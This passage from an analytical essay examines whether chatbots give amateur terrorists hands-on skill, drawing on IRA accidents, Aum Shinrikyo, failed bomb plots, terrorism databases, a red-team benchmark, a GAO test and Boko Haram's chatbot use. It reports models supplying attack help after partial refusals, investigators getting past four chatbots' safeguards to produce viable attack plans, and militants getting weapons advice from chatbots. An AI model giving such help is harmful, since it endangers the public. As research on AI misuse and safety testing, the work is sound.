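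The bombs also killed people who had no part in making them. In June 1970 an explosion at the home of Thomas McCool, an IRA member in Derry, killed him and two daughters, aged nine and four according to CAIN's *Chronological Listing*. In May 1972 another explosion killed eight people, four of them IRA members, in the Short Strand, a nationalist district of Belfast.

Rachel Kowalski's *Micro-Patterns of Violence*, an Oxford thesis on the group's first decade, gives the fullest account of why this kept happening. Recruits arrived faster than the organisation could train them. Joe Cahill, one of its founders, remembered that for many volunteers "their first training with weapons was when they went out to fire them". Seán Mac Stíofáin, the chief of staff, claimed that Derry had kept a waiting list instead of cutting corners. Kowalski thinks Cahill's version is probably closer to the truth for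 the early 1970s.

An intelligence report of January 1973 on the IRA's rural units found that members who had been on training courses could not apply what they had learned at home, and that some blew themselves up. According to the report, they learned effectively only "by working with an expert or by slowly learning the hard way". The report came from the IRA's enemies, who may have enjoyed its failures but also had good reason to judge its abilities accurately.

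John Crawley served in the United States Marines before joining the IRA in 1980. In a memoir that Kowalski quotes, he rated the IRA's explosives training as good, because the engineering department taught people to use devices it had designed itself. He thought the firearms training was poor, because the instructors knew too little and the organisation did not share the expertise of members who had been soldiers. Ammunition was also short, which probably limited target practice.

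Records seldom list ignorance of a fact as the cause of a death. The clearest case of it is a volunteer who died while handling a revolver in England in 1974. The coroner called it misadventure and said that the volunteer had lacked "elementary knowledge" of the weapon. Explosions usually killed the people who knew what had happened, but Jack McCabe, who was fatally injured by a blast in Dublin in December 1971, is said to have lived long enough to tell comrades about the mistake.

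The number of IRA members killed by the group's own actions peaked in 1972 and then generally fell, which Kowalski takes as a sign that the campaign matured to some extent. However, 1972 was also the most violent year of the conflict, so part of the fall must reflect fewer attempts. The accidents also continued. In November 1991, after the IRA had been making bombs for two decades, Patricia Black, aged 18, and Frank Ryan, aged 26, died in St Albans while trying to attack a military band. The Independent describes them as inexperienced. The organisation knew a great deal by then, but this did not make its newest members skilled. A novice with a well-informed chatbot would be in a similar position.

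Some of these deaths may have had little to do with know-how, since people running from the police make mistakes they would not make at a workbench. The Irish News' *Republicans to remember four IRA men killed in premature blast 50 years* (2022) describes an earlier explosion in the Short Strand, in February 1972. According to one report, a policeman had spotted the team and forced it to abandon its plan.

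### Educated men who failed

In an article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney used two British plots to argue that well-educated people do not necessarily make good terrorists. He contrasted the four men who attacked London's transport network on 7 July 2005 with those behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. He described the first group as petty criminals and the second as medical doctors. The 2005 attack killed 56 people, including the bombers. Kenney wrote that the doctors lacked the criminals' bomb-making skills.

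Kenney oversimplified the contrast between the 2005 and 2007 attackers. Two of the 2005 bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, had studied at university, and Khan had worked as a mentor in a primary school. Of the two men who carried out the 2007 attacks, Bilal Abdulla was a doctor, but Kafeel Ahmed was an engineer. Ahmed's background partly supports Kenney, because an engineering degree seems more relevant to the task than a medical one and still did not lead to success. Two plots cannot show how much education matters in general, but they do show that a degree does not guarantee success. Mumford adds that many modern recruits are well-educated, high-achieving young people, so one would expect to find graduates among the failures as well as the successes.

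Training in Pakistan apparently mattered for two of the 2005 London bombers, Khan and Tanweer, though Kenney gave more weight to their local knowledge. Officials at first believed that the four bombers had radicalised themselves and acted entirely on their own, which the chapter *The 7/7 London Underground Bombing, Not So Homegrown* calls a misconception. Nobody has established publicly how much help they had with the bombs. According to the government's official account, somebody experienced had more likely than not advised them, while the committee that oversees the British intelligence agencies thought the work took less expertise than that would suggest.

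Training in Pakistan did not guarantee success either. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after the first attack, four men tried to repeat it and their bombs failed. Their leader, Muktar Said Ibrahim, had travelled to Pakistan the previous winter and, according to the prosecution, trained there at about the same time as Khan and Tanweer. The defendants said the devices were a hoax and were never meant to work, but the jury did not believe them. The two groups' preparation seems similar, and the trial did not need to establish why one succeeded and the other failed.

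Of these cases, Faisal Shahzad's attempt in New York most resembles a person working with a chatbot. Shahzad, a naturalised American with a master's degree in business, left a car bomb in Times Square on 1 May 2010. It did not go off, and street vendors alerted the police. He told the court that he had spent several weeks with the Pakistani Taliban, but only about five days learning to make bombs. Prosecutors said that he and the group also kept in touch over the Internet after he returned home.

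Shahzad had an education, a short course and people to consult at a distance. He worked on the bomb alone, and the attempt failed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that remote advice can replace supervised practice, because the public record does not show how often he asked for help or how good the replies were. The comparison with chatbots is also limited because a chatbot is available at any hour, and people hiding in Waziristan were not.

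### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult in RAND's case studies, pursued chemical and biological weapons. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a large fortune, its own buildings and members with university training in science. The police were slow to interfere because it had the status of a religious organisation.

The cult's chemical attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and injured thousands, but its biological weapons apparently killed nobody. The cult had trained scientists working on both, so scientific training alone did not determine the outcome.

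Nobody in Aum had done such work before. Its scientists could read the technical literature without help, but they had no older colleague to learn from, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's veterans needed years to learn even with one. The cult made this worse by prizing devotion to its leader, Shoko Asahara, and letting his shifting ambitions set its priorities. It also rushed the Tokyo attack because its leaders expected a police raid.

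Aum is a difficult case for the view that chatbots mostly help groups with expertise. It had qualified people who, on that view, should have made good use of outside information, yet it accomplished far less than it wanted. Supporters can reply that its scientists came from neighbouring fields. A doctorate in one branch of biology or chemistry does not make somebody competent in another, and a good adviser might have helped them bridge the gap. It might have, but the secrecy, haste and deference to Asahara would have remained, and an adviser is of limited use to an organisation whose members cannot safely report bad news.

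### What was missing

Any classification of these cases is rough. In *Post-Mortem* (2009), Michael McKeown looked back on three decades of classifying deaths in Northern Ireland and warned that classification "imposes a pseudo order and coherence on events". The table is as specific as the published accounts allow.

| Case | What the people involved had | What the record suggests they lacked |
|---|---|---|
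| Greenwich Village, 1970 | Materials and a private place to work | Experience, meaning a teacher, practice or both; perhaps discipline |
| Provisional IRA, early 1970s | Materials, manuals, short courses | Time to train, practice, good instructors |
| London, 21 July 2005 | Training abroad for the leader | Unclear |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Medical and engineering education | Practice, on Kenney's account |
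| Times Square, 2010 | A few days' training and distant advisers | Practice, and a teacher at hand |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Money, premises, trained scientists | An experienced teacher, time, discipline |

A chatbot could in principle do part of what a missing teacher does by passing on what an expert would say. But according to the 1973 report on the IRA, the experts who made a difference there worked alongside the volunteers, which a chatbot cannot do. The written record does not show whether the IRA's novices needed the experts' advice or their presence more.

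A chatbot cannot replace practice. Good advice may reduce the number of attempts a learner needs, as the potter's case showed, but the amateurs in these cases often had no chance to try again after their first serious mistake.

A chatbot can save hours of looking things up, but it cannot add weeks to a training course when recruits are arriving quickly or delay the police raid that Aum's leaders feared. In the published accounts, the time that groups lacked was nearly always the kind a chatbot cannot provide. None of the accounts describes plotters who ran out of time because they were still searching for information.

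Of the things these amateurs lacked, discipline seems the one chatbots are least likely to supply. A chatbot might tell someone to slow down, but people often ignore such advice even from friends, and quick answers may encourage haste.

A shortage of materials did not decide the outcome of any case in the table, but this is probably because of how cases come to light. People who cannot get what they need rarely get as far as an accident or a failed attack, so their cases go unrecorded. If there are many such people, the well-known failures make lack of know-how look like a more common obstacle than it is, and make chatbots, which cannot supply materials, look more useful to amateurs than they would be.

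The record of the explosions usually doesn't show whether the amateurs lacked a fact or lacked practice, because the evidence was lost with the people who died. Trial records are little better, because prosecutors have to prove what the defendants intended but don't have to explain why they carried it out badly. Harry Collins observed that different kinds of missing knowledge feel alike to the learner, and historians have the same difficulty telling them apart.

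### Which failures reach the record

The cases above come overwhelmingly from rich countries with courts and a free press, where an explosion in a house makes the news. An accident in a remote camp may have no outside witnesses. Outsiders learned of the fatal motorcycle training in Nigeria only because former members of Boko Haram described it to a researcher. Insurgents have probably had far more fatal accidents while learning than anyone has recorded, which means the published record understates how dangerous learning is for the kind of group most likely to use chatbots at scale.

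Reporters get things wrong even when they are present. The Independent wrote that the 1970 Derry explosion killed "two women", but CAIN lists two small girls. The rules for compiling lists can also mislead. McKeown points out that a widely used index of deaths in Northern Ireland at first left out paramilitaries who died when a gun went off by accident but included those who died in premature explosions. That version would have given readers the impression that the IRA had fatal accidents only with bombs. Kowalski found that IRA members accidentally shot seven of their own volunteers in the 1970s alone.

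START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, runs the Global Terrorism Database, which holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 and has stricter rules. START's *Codebook* (2021) counts an attack only if the attackers were "out the door" and on their way, which excludes planning, reconnaissance and gathering supplies. The database records a planted bomb that does not go off as an unsuccessful attack, and one that does as a success, even if it hurts nobody and achieves none of the attackers' aims.

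This definition is useful for studying skill because it roughly measures whether the method worked. It counts the attack of 7 July 2005 as a success, and that of 21 July and the Times Square attempt as unsuccessful attacks. It excludes people who blow themselves up at home while making a bomb, because they never set out to attack. Greenwich Village and many of the IRA's accidents are left out for this reason. A failure rate calculated from the database therefore omits the deaths that reveal most about what beginners cannot do.

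Foiled plots are missing too, as START's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* uses the term "plot attrition" for the loss of plots before they become attacks, whether the police or something else stops them. Using data on jihadism in Europe, it finds that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or only attacks.

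Suppose 100 groups in a country plan attacks. The police stop 70, and 15 of the remaining 30 succeed. If chatbots made the attackers more skilled, 20 of the 30 might succeed. If chatbots instead left their skill unchanged but spared them some risky meetings with trainers, the police might stop only 60, and at the old success rate 20 of the remaining 40 would succeed. Newspaper readers would see successes rise from 15 to 20 in both cases. Researchers with a database that also recorded failed attacks could distinguish the cases, because the success rate would rise to two in three in the first and stay at one in two in the second. To see why the number of attacks had risen, they would also need data on foiled plots.

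START (2017) examined 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. It coded separately whether each plot was completed, successful, failed or foiled, so one plot could fall under several headings. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) calls attacks that took place the "proverbial tip of the iceberg" and adds that success and failure are often difficult to tell apart, which makes such labels hard to apply.

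Foiled plots tend to look incompetent because the plotters were caught, but an arrest may only reflect poor secrecy and doesn't show whether the weapon would have worked. Some of the plotters may also be unusually hapless. Civil liberties groups have suggested that people who plan attacks alongside government informants and undercover agents are unlike real terrorists. *American Jihadi Terrorism* set out to examine this claim by comparing unsuccessful plots with killings. If the groups are right, many people on a list of American foiled plots would never have got far without the informant, and the list will make amateurs look more helpless than they are.

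Governments and their supporters benefit from a long list of foiled plots. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gave most of the credit to the Bush administration's security policies. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) noted that organisations which study federal prosecutions considered such claims exaggerated, and that little research had examined how and why plots fail. Kenney tried to avoid the problem by studying attacks that had succeeded, reasoning that well-publicised failures would give him a sample of incompetent attackers. His choice biases the sample towards competent ones, though he found plenty of mistakes in the successful attacks too.

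A long run of failures can also be a poor guide to the next attempt. The researcher who wrote the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* had completed a master's thesis on terrorism in Europe that covered only plots that never became attacks. In the month the thesis was submitted, the Madrid train bombers carried out what was then the deadliest attack by Islamist militants in Europe.

None of these collections can yet show whether chatbots have changed the failure rate. START lost its funding after collecting part of the data for 2021, so the published database ends in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Restarting it would not give a clean before-and-after comparison. When START changed its collection methods in 2012, the number of recorded attacks rose sharply, and its researchers attributed part of the rise to the change.

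## Whether a chatbot's answers turn into hands-on skill

Historians cannot tell whether amateur bomb-makers who died in accidents lacked information or practice, because they cannot see what would have happened had the bomb-makers known more. Experiments can get closer to an answer because researchers control what each learner has to work with. But most experimenters have graded what chatbots write, which is quick and cheap, without testing whether anyone could do the task after reading it.

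### Grading the answers

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the first results from a benchmark that Adam Hadley's team built to compare 27 models on nearly 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses of AI. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift. The German broadcaster DW reports 32 per cent, but based on a little over 2,300 requests.

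Full refusals made up 57 per cent of responses, and roughly three in four of the other 43 per cent gave usable help. Two of the 27 models had lost their safeguards before the test and complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, but they explain little of the overall result. Leaving them out would lower the 43 per cent only to about 39, assuming every model was asked the same number of questions.

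Graders credited a model with uplift only if its answers added something to what a competent person would have found by searching the web. For the most dangerous kinds of weapon, they also had to consider accuracy, because a wrong answer does not help the user, however confident it sounds.

This comparison can understate or overstate how much a model helps a beginner. A beginner searches worse than a competent person, so the model may add more than the grade suggests. But a grader can recognise a useful addition that a beginner would skim past or misread. The grade therefore measures how much new information an answer contains for a hypothetical reader who can use it.

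Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses on its list. That is fair for what models will disclose, since a persistent user would get more, but the results don't set a minimum for what people will learn to do, which could be nothing.

A second round in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it gave a single full and specific reply on a mass-casualty topic or scored under 90 out of 100. This standard is sensible for a safety test, because one answer might matter, but it is very strict. A model that gave such an answer to one in every 200 mass-casualty questions would fail a test with 100 of them about 39 per cent of the time. The share of models that failed therefore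 measures something different from the share of responses that gave uplift, which was a third, and the October figure does not mean that models got worse over the summer.

The October round also shows how much a model's willingness to answer can change without any change in its knowledge. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that a small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards in place and about 3 without them, when it answered almost anything. Removing the safeguards added no knowledge, however, and a small model has less to disclose than a large one. The same researchers found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

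Refusals also matter little for much of what an armed group might want to know. Any of these models will answer a mechanic's question about a truck engine, and that answer may be more useful to the group than anything on the benchmark.

### Whole plans

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to draw up complete plans for attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them each time. The work took less than 12 hours on each platform.

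In its report, published on 18 November 2026, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new". It was impressed that the platforms combined the information into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise have taken weeks or months. That is a saving in time, though GAO does not describe a comparison team that did the same work without AI. The failed amateurs also do not seem to have lacked time for searching.

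GAO checked that the plans were feasible through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Such an expert is well placed to judge whether instructions are correct, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with weapons scientists suggest that it is harder for experts to judge whether a beginner could follow them.

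The investigators randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and ran the test once on each platform. One run can show that something is possible, which was GAO's purpose, but not how often it would happen. The four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, discusses the GAO result alongside her interviews with former Boko Haram members. Those interviews at least concern people who acted on what they read, whereas GAO's investigators had no reason to build anything.

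### Answering with a chatbot's help

Researchers can test people who use chatbots, rather than the chatbots alone, by having them answer questions instead of doing lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the Internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with only the Internet attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

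A substitute for tacit knowledge should narrow the gap between beginners and experts in this way. But the models often did even better working alone, so it is doubtful how much of the skill was the novices' own. The novices may have copied correct answers without learning to do the work themselves.

The experiment with mathematics tutors by Cho and colleagues is stronger evidence of learning, because its novices had to write their own replies to new mistakes. They first read guidance that GPT-4o had distilled from experts' replies and saw it applied to three example conversations. For some versions of the guidance, GPT-4o was given real tutoring conversations before it wrote, and for others it had to rely on its general training. In one version it also had to fit everything into three steps, to match the experts' account. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method needs enough examples of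 experts at work, freedom over the form of the guidance and a sufficiently capable model. They also tried general tips on correcting students, and tips on marking essays, to rule out that any sensible advice would work.

For a manual skill, the record of experts at work would have to be something like film, because a written description would leave out much of what their hands were doing. The tutoring exercise was also short, with one practice question and five real ones, and it does not show whether anyone could still do the task a month later.

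### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) introduce their experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by noting that little was known about whether high benchmark scores lead to better work in a physical laboratory. They cite several works on this point, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or lasted a short time.

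The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the Internet, and the other 76 to use the Internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use chatbots, so that familiarity would not decide the outcome. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals played little part.

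The participants then worked alone on five tasks that made up a demanding project. They were taught only safety and could not ask one another or anyone online for help. They had to find out for themselves how to do each task and what to request from the stores, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each had come from.

Completing the project's core required success at three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) did this, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from chatbots cutting the chance of completing the core by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

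Too few participants finished the trial to support further conclusions. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent would finish with the Internet and 40 per cent with chatbots. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the completion rates observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, so it would be wrong to report the result as proof that chatbots do not help.

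Participants with chatbots succeeded more often than those without at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, the routine skill of keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 per cent without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, it was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. But excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, and the test was one-sided, meaning it was only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach.

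After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots would make success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5 per cent probability that chatbots helped at all. At 21 of the 22 points where they measured progress, more of the chatbot group had got that far. The pooled figure is the best available estimate of how much chatbots raise hands-on success for complete beginners, and it is modest and uncertain.

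The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the study's funders, and AI companies have an interest in low estimates of how much chatbots help. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and took part in discussions of the study's design, but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

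### Why good answers did so little

The estimated gain in accuracy in the computer-based study was 2.63 times or more, while the estimated gain in success in the laboratory trial was 2.62 times or less, so the ranges narrowly miss overlapping. Participants did different tasks in the two studies, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to need explaining.

The chatbots are part of the explanation. They gave serviceable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often made mistakes on another task that called for detailed analysis. On that task, people with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the others but chose correctly no more often. Collins and Thorne would expect this difference between the tasks, because cell culture is an old craft with a huge literature, while the other task depended on details specific to the project.

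The users also left much of what the chatbots could do unused. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, though several of the tasks depend on how something looks. Those who used chatbots more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. Andrew Bean and colleagues found a similar difficulty with medical advice.

Over the weeks of the trial, participants with chatbots came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching somebody do delicate work may convey it better than text can. If so, the Internet was already supplying some of the tacit knowledge that Kenney thought in 2010 it conveyed badly, and the chatbots had less left to add.

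The control group's results are evidence against the view that practical skills need a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture hard, because people traditionally learn its clean technique and visual judgements from a mentor. But more than half of the control group, who had neither chatbots nor teachers, learned it using videos, a supply of materials and repeated attempts, which were essential. Few of them, however, could do the whole project.

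The cell culture task also gives the best support for the view that chatbots shorten learning. Participants with chatbots succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. There were no clear similar gains on the harder tasks, where they would have mattered more.

There is only indirect evidence for the view that chatbots mostly help groups with expertise. Hong and colleagues think experts can fit suggestions into their existing work and spot the wrong ones, which may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. In the trial, previous biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the chatbots helped with cell culture. But every participant was close to a beginner, so the trial could not have compared how much chatbots help novices and experts.

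### From a teaching laboratory to an armed group

The trial gave each participant at most 156 hours, but an armed group can give a member years, as the Provisional IRA did with its engineers. In a longer trial, the chatbot group might have turned its lead at the intermediate points into more finished projects, or the other group might have caught up, in which case the chatbots would only have saved time. Catching up seems more likely for simple skills, which most people eventually learn, while a lasting advantage seems more likely for long projects that people abandon when they are stuck.

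In other ways the participants had advantages that militants would probably lack. They worked in a fully equipped building, were paid, and received a bonus for finishing. The researchers had already bought all the materials, and half the participants were studying biology. A group in hiding would have to find the materials and set up the workshop itself, two tasks the trial deliberately left out. Both halves of the trial had these advantages, so they affect the overall success rate more than the difference the chatbot makes. But advice is also less useful when conditions differ from those described in books, which may be why the chatbots did better on routine work.

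Chatbots could help militants more than students because militants may have much poorer alternatives. The trial's comparison group had fast access to video in a language all its members could understand. A fighter in a remote camp may have a weak connection and little English, so a short text reply in a local language may be the best advice available. The uplift over such poor alternatives could be well above 1.42, even if the fighter's final level of skill were well below that of the students in Massachusetts.

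Danger changes the calculation more than any other factor. In the trial, a failed attempt took an afternoon, and people could try again without limit. The table instead follows hypothetical learners for whom some failures are fatal, and who keep trying until they succeed or die. It multiplies the chance of success per attempt by 1.4, an estimate taken from the trial.

| Invented learners | Success at each attempt | Chance that a failure is fatal | Share who succeed before a fatal failure |
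|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| Chatbot | 7% | 10% | 43% |
| Chatbot, and less care | 7% | 20% | 27% |

If failure were harmless and time unlimited, everyone in all three rows would eventually succeed. A safe trial can therefore miss a difference that would appear in a dangerous craft. In the last row, learners who trust a fluent answer and take less care could do worse than if they had never asked, even though the advice itself was better than nothing. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to find out which row is closest to the truth, but the trial gives some reason to worry about the last one, since the people with chatbots acted sooner but did not make better choices.

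The trial's rules stopped participants from helping one another, so its results apply much more to a person acting alone than to a group. A group can divide the work, and it does not need every recruit to succeed. Nine of the 153 participants (6 per cent) finished the core tasks. In any craft with that success rate, a group that trained 20 people separately would have about a 70 per cent chance of ending up with at least one who could do the work, and that person could then teach the rest. The average therefore understates the risk from an organisation with plenty of recruits and a safe place to train them, though most small cells have neither.

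Laboratory work is also only one kind of skill. Learning to shoot, ride a motorcycle under fire or fly a small drone depends more on quick movement than on following a long procedure, so a chatbot's advice should help less. Planning a route or working out why an engine will not start depends more on knowledge, so results from text-based tasks may be a better guide for those skills.

### Models that have since been replaced

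Participants in the laboratory trial started with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. They got access to GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By December 2026 these models were at least 15 months old, and all three companies had released much stronger ones. There seems to have been no comparable laboratory trial with later models.

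Medical trials also lag behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. For preprints, which researchers post online before journal review, the median was three months. The average delay across all medical studies grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen by the spring of 2026. Hong and colleagues had a shorter delay than most, publishing within six months of the release of the newest model in their trial.

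Stronger models should remove some of the obstacles the participants faced. They make fewer mistakes in analysis, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, released after the trial, that reduce such errors considerably. People are also getting used to chatbots and may ask them better questions. A chatbot that asked its user for a photograph, or watched through a camera, could partly make up for beginners not knowing what to mention.

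Other limits depend much less on the model. Cells take days to grow, and people need repetition to learn manual skills. Even with a perfect adviser, the participants would have had the same eight weeks, and some would have run out of time. This limits uplift in any task where waiting and practising take up most of the time, though the trial cannot show by how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

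Graded tests keep pace with new models better than trials do because they need no learners. Tech Against Terrorism expanded its testing from 27 models to more than 130 in about three months. So policymakers have recent evidence about what chatbots will say, but old evidence about what people can do with the answers. A trial that began now and took as long as the one in Massachusetts would produce results in the summer of 2027, when developers might already have replaced the models it tested.

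## What armed groups and plotters have gained from chatbots so far

Militants in north-eastern Nigeria were asking chatbots questions about two years before the students in Massachusetts started their trial. Antonia Juelich collected their testimony for *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of Boko Haram that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published in July 2026. It describes an armed group's use of chatbots in more detail than any earlier study. It is good evidence of what the fighters used chatbots for, but much weaker evidence of how far chatbots improved their skills, because nobody assigned the fighters to groups at random or counted their failures.

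### Who spoke to Juelich

Boko Haram has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They probably knew the practical work well, but they were not a cross-section of the group.

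In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on the group for almost a decade and still had to build a great deal of trust before people would talk. She held 57 interviews with 27 people, about two each, which gave her some chance to return to a story and look for contradictions. The two rival factions also described similar arrangements, although they were trained through different contacts. This makes it less likely that they invented their accounts, but both may have picked up the same enthusiasm from their trainers. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

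Juelich writes that she held her interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Most of her interviewees could speak only about the period up to 2024, and one about 2025, so some were recalling events from two or three years earlier and describing chatbots that companies have since replaced. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, but those are the years the interviewees were describing.

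### What members asked for

The most sensitive use was help with weapons. Former members said they had asked chatbots to identify equipment captured from the army, find out why a weapon was not working, and help design explosive devices. They said their explosives became more powerful as a result. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that some described devices that caused fewer casualties among their own members, and better armed drones.

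Ryan Brobst's hypothetical scenario, in which militants capture an unfamiliar weapon and have an AI system translate the manual, therefore has a rough real-life counterpart. Chatbots probably helped most reliably with identifying captured weapons and their purpose, because that requires only knowledge that is already written down. The testimony does not show how well the group then used or maintained such weapons.

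ISWAP's drones are harder to credit to chatbots. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that recorded drone strikes worldwide rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and that 565 armed groups, including national militaries, carried out at least one. While ISWAP was consulting chatbots, it could also have learned from many of these groups or from its foreign trainers.

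Members also asked for tactical advice before and during operations. Afterwards they described what had gone wrong and asked for improvements. In RAND's terms this would be interpretation, which the Tamil Tigers and the Provisional IRA did without chatbots. A chatbot can add information about other wars, but its only information about the operation is what the commander types. If he blames his men for a bad plan, he may get a fluent analysis of their failings, especially from a model that tends to flatter.

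Much of the other use was ordinary. One former member said that "they would ask the AI" whenever they did not clearly understand something. Juelich told AFP that the Internet and experienced commanders had long helped jihadists, but she thought it was new that they could get step-by-step instructions and ask specific questions. In a Washington Examiner interview about the study, national security expert Rebecca Hersman called such help "operational assistance" and said it could remove obstacles that have traditionally complicated terrorist operations.

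Some interviewees said they were open to weapons of mass destruction, but the group's actual use of AI remained conventional.

### Who was allowed to ask

Both factions set up AI units, which former commanders said had between five and 20 people each. Their members worked behind the front line, where they asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained commanders to use the tools. Most ordinary fighters could not use the chatbots themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back the same way. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access partly to keep control.

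The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions staffed the units with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers and weapons specialists. An experienced person therefore reads each answer before anyone acts on it, a check that a lone beginner lacks. The arrangement also fits the idea of absorptive capacity, that people need related knowledge to use new information well. But because the factions kept chatbots from nearly everyone else, the interviews cannot show whether novices would have gained less.

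Restricting access also has a drawback. The fighter holding the weapon was usually not the person talking to the chatbot, so the fighter's observations had to pass up the chain of command and could easily lose detail, particularly if the news was bad.

Foreign jihadists taught the commanders how to use the chatbots. Former ISWAP members described repeated in-person sessions between 2023 and 2025, one with 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander remembers dozens of members gathered around a big screen and says it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. The trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and were available to help afterwards.

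People needed human trainers to learn to use chatbots, but much of what the trainers taught was probably relational tacit knowledge, which they could explain in person. Commanders could learn it in a few sessions, whereas learning a craft takes years. If so, the practice could spread quickly. Juelich thinks it is moving through the same networks that have long carried weapons skills and knowledge of drones between jihadist groups. She also writes that similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State, but she infers this from how Islamic State shares technology, since she interviewed only people from Boko Haram.

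ISWAP apparently still relies on human trainers for other things. In July 2026, the Nigerian military blamed three foreign operatives for a failed attack in Borno, where much of the insurgency takes place. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that one of them is believed to be ISWAP's overall trainer. The military called its analysis preliminary, and it has an interest in presenting the insurgency as foreign. But if the analysis is right, ISWAP still wanted an experienced human teacher after about three years with chatbots.

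HSToday suggests that the units make this capability more durable than any single member's knowledge. That is partly true, because a group can still use a chatbot after its engineers are killed, as Islamic State's were in the siege of Mosul. But the units depend on working accounts, an internet connection and contacts abroad, any of which the group could lose. Their members are also the skilled people the group would find hardest to replace.

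### Accuracy in place of trial and error

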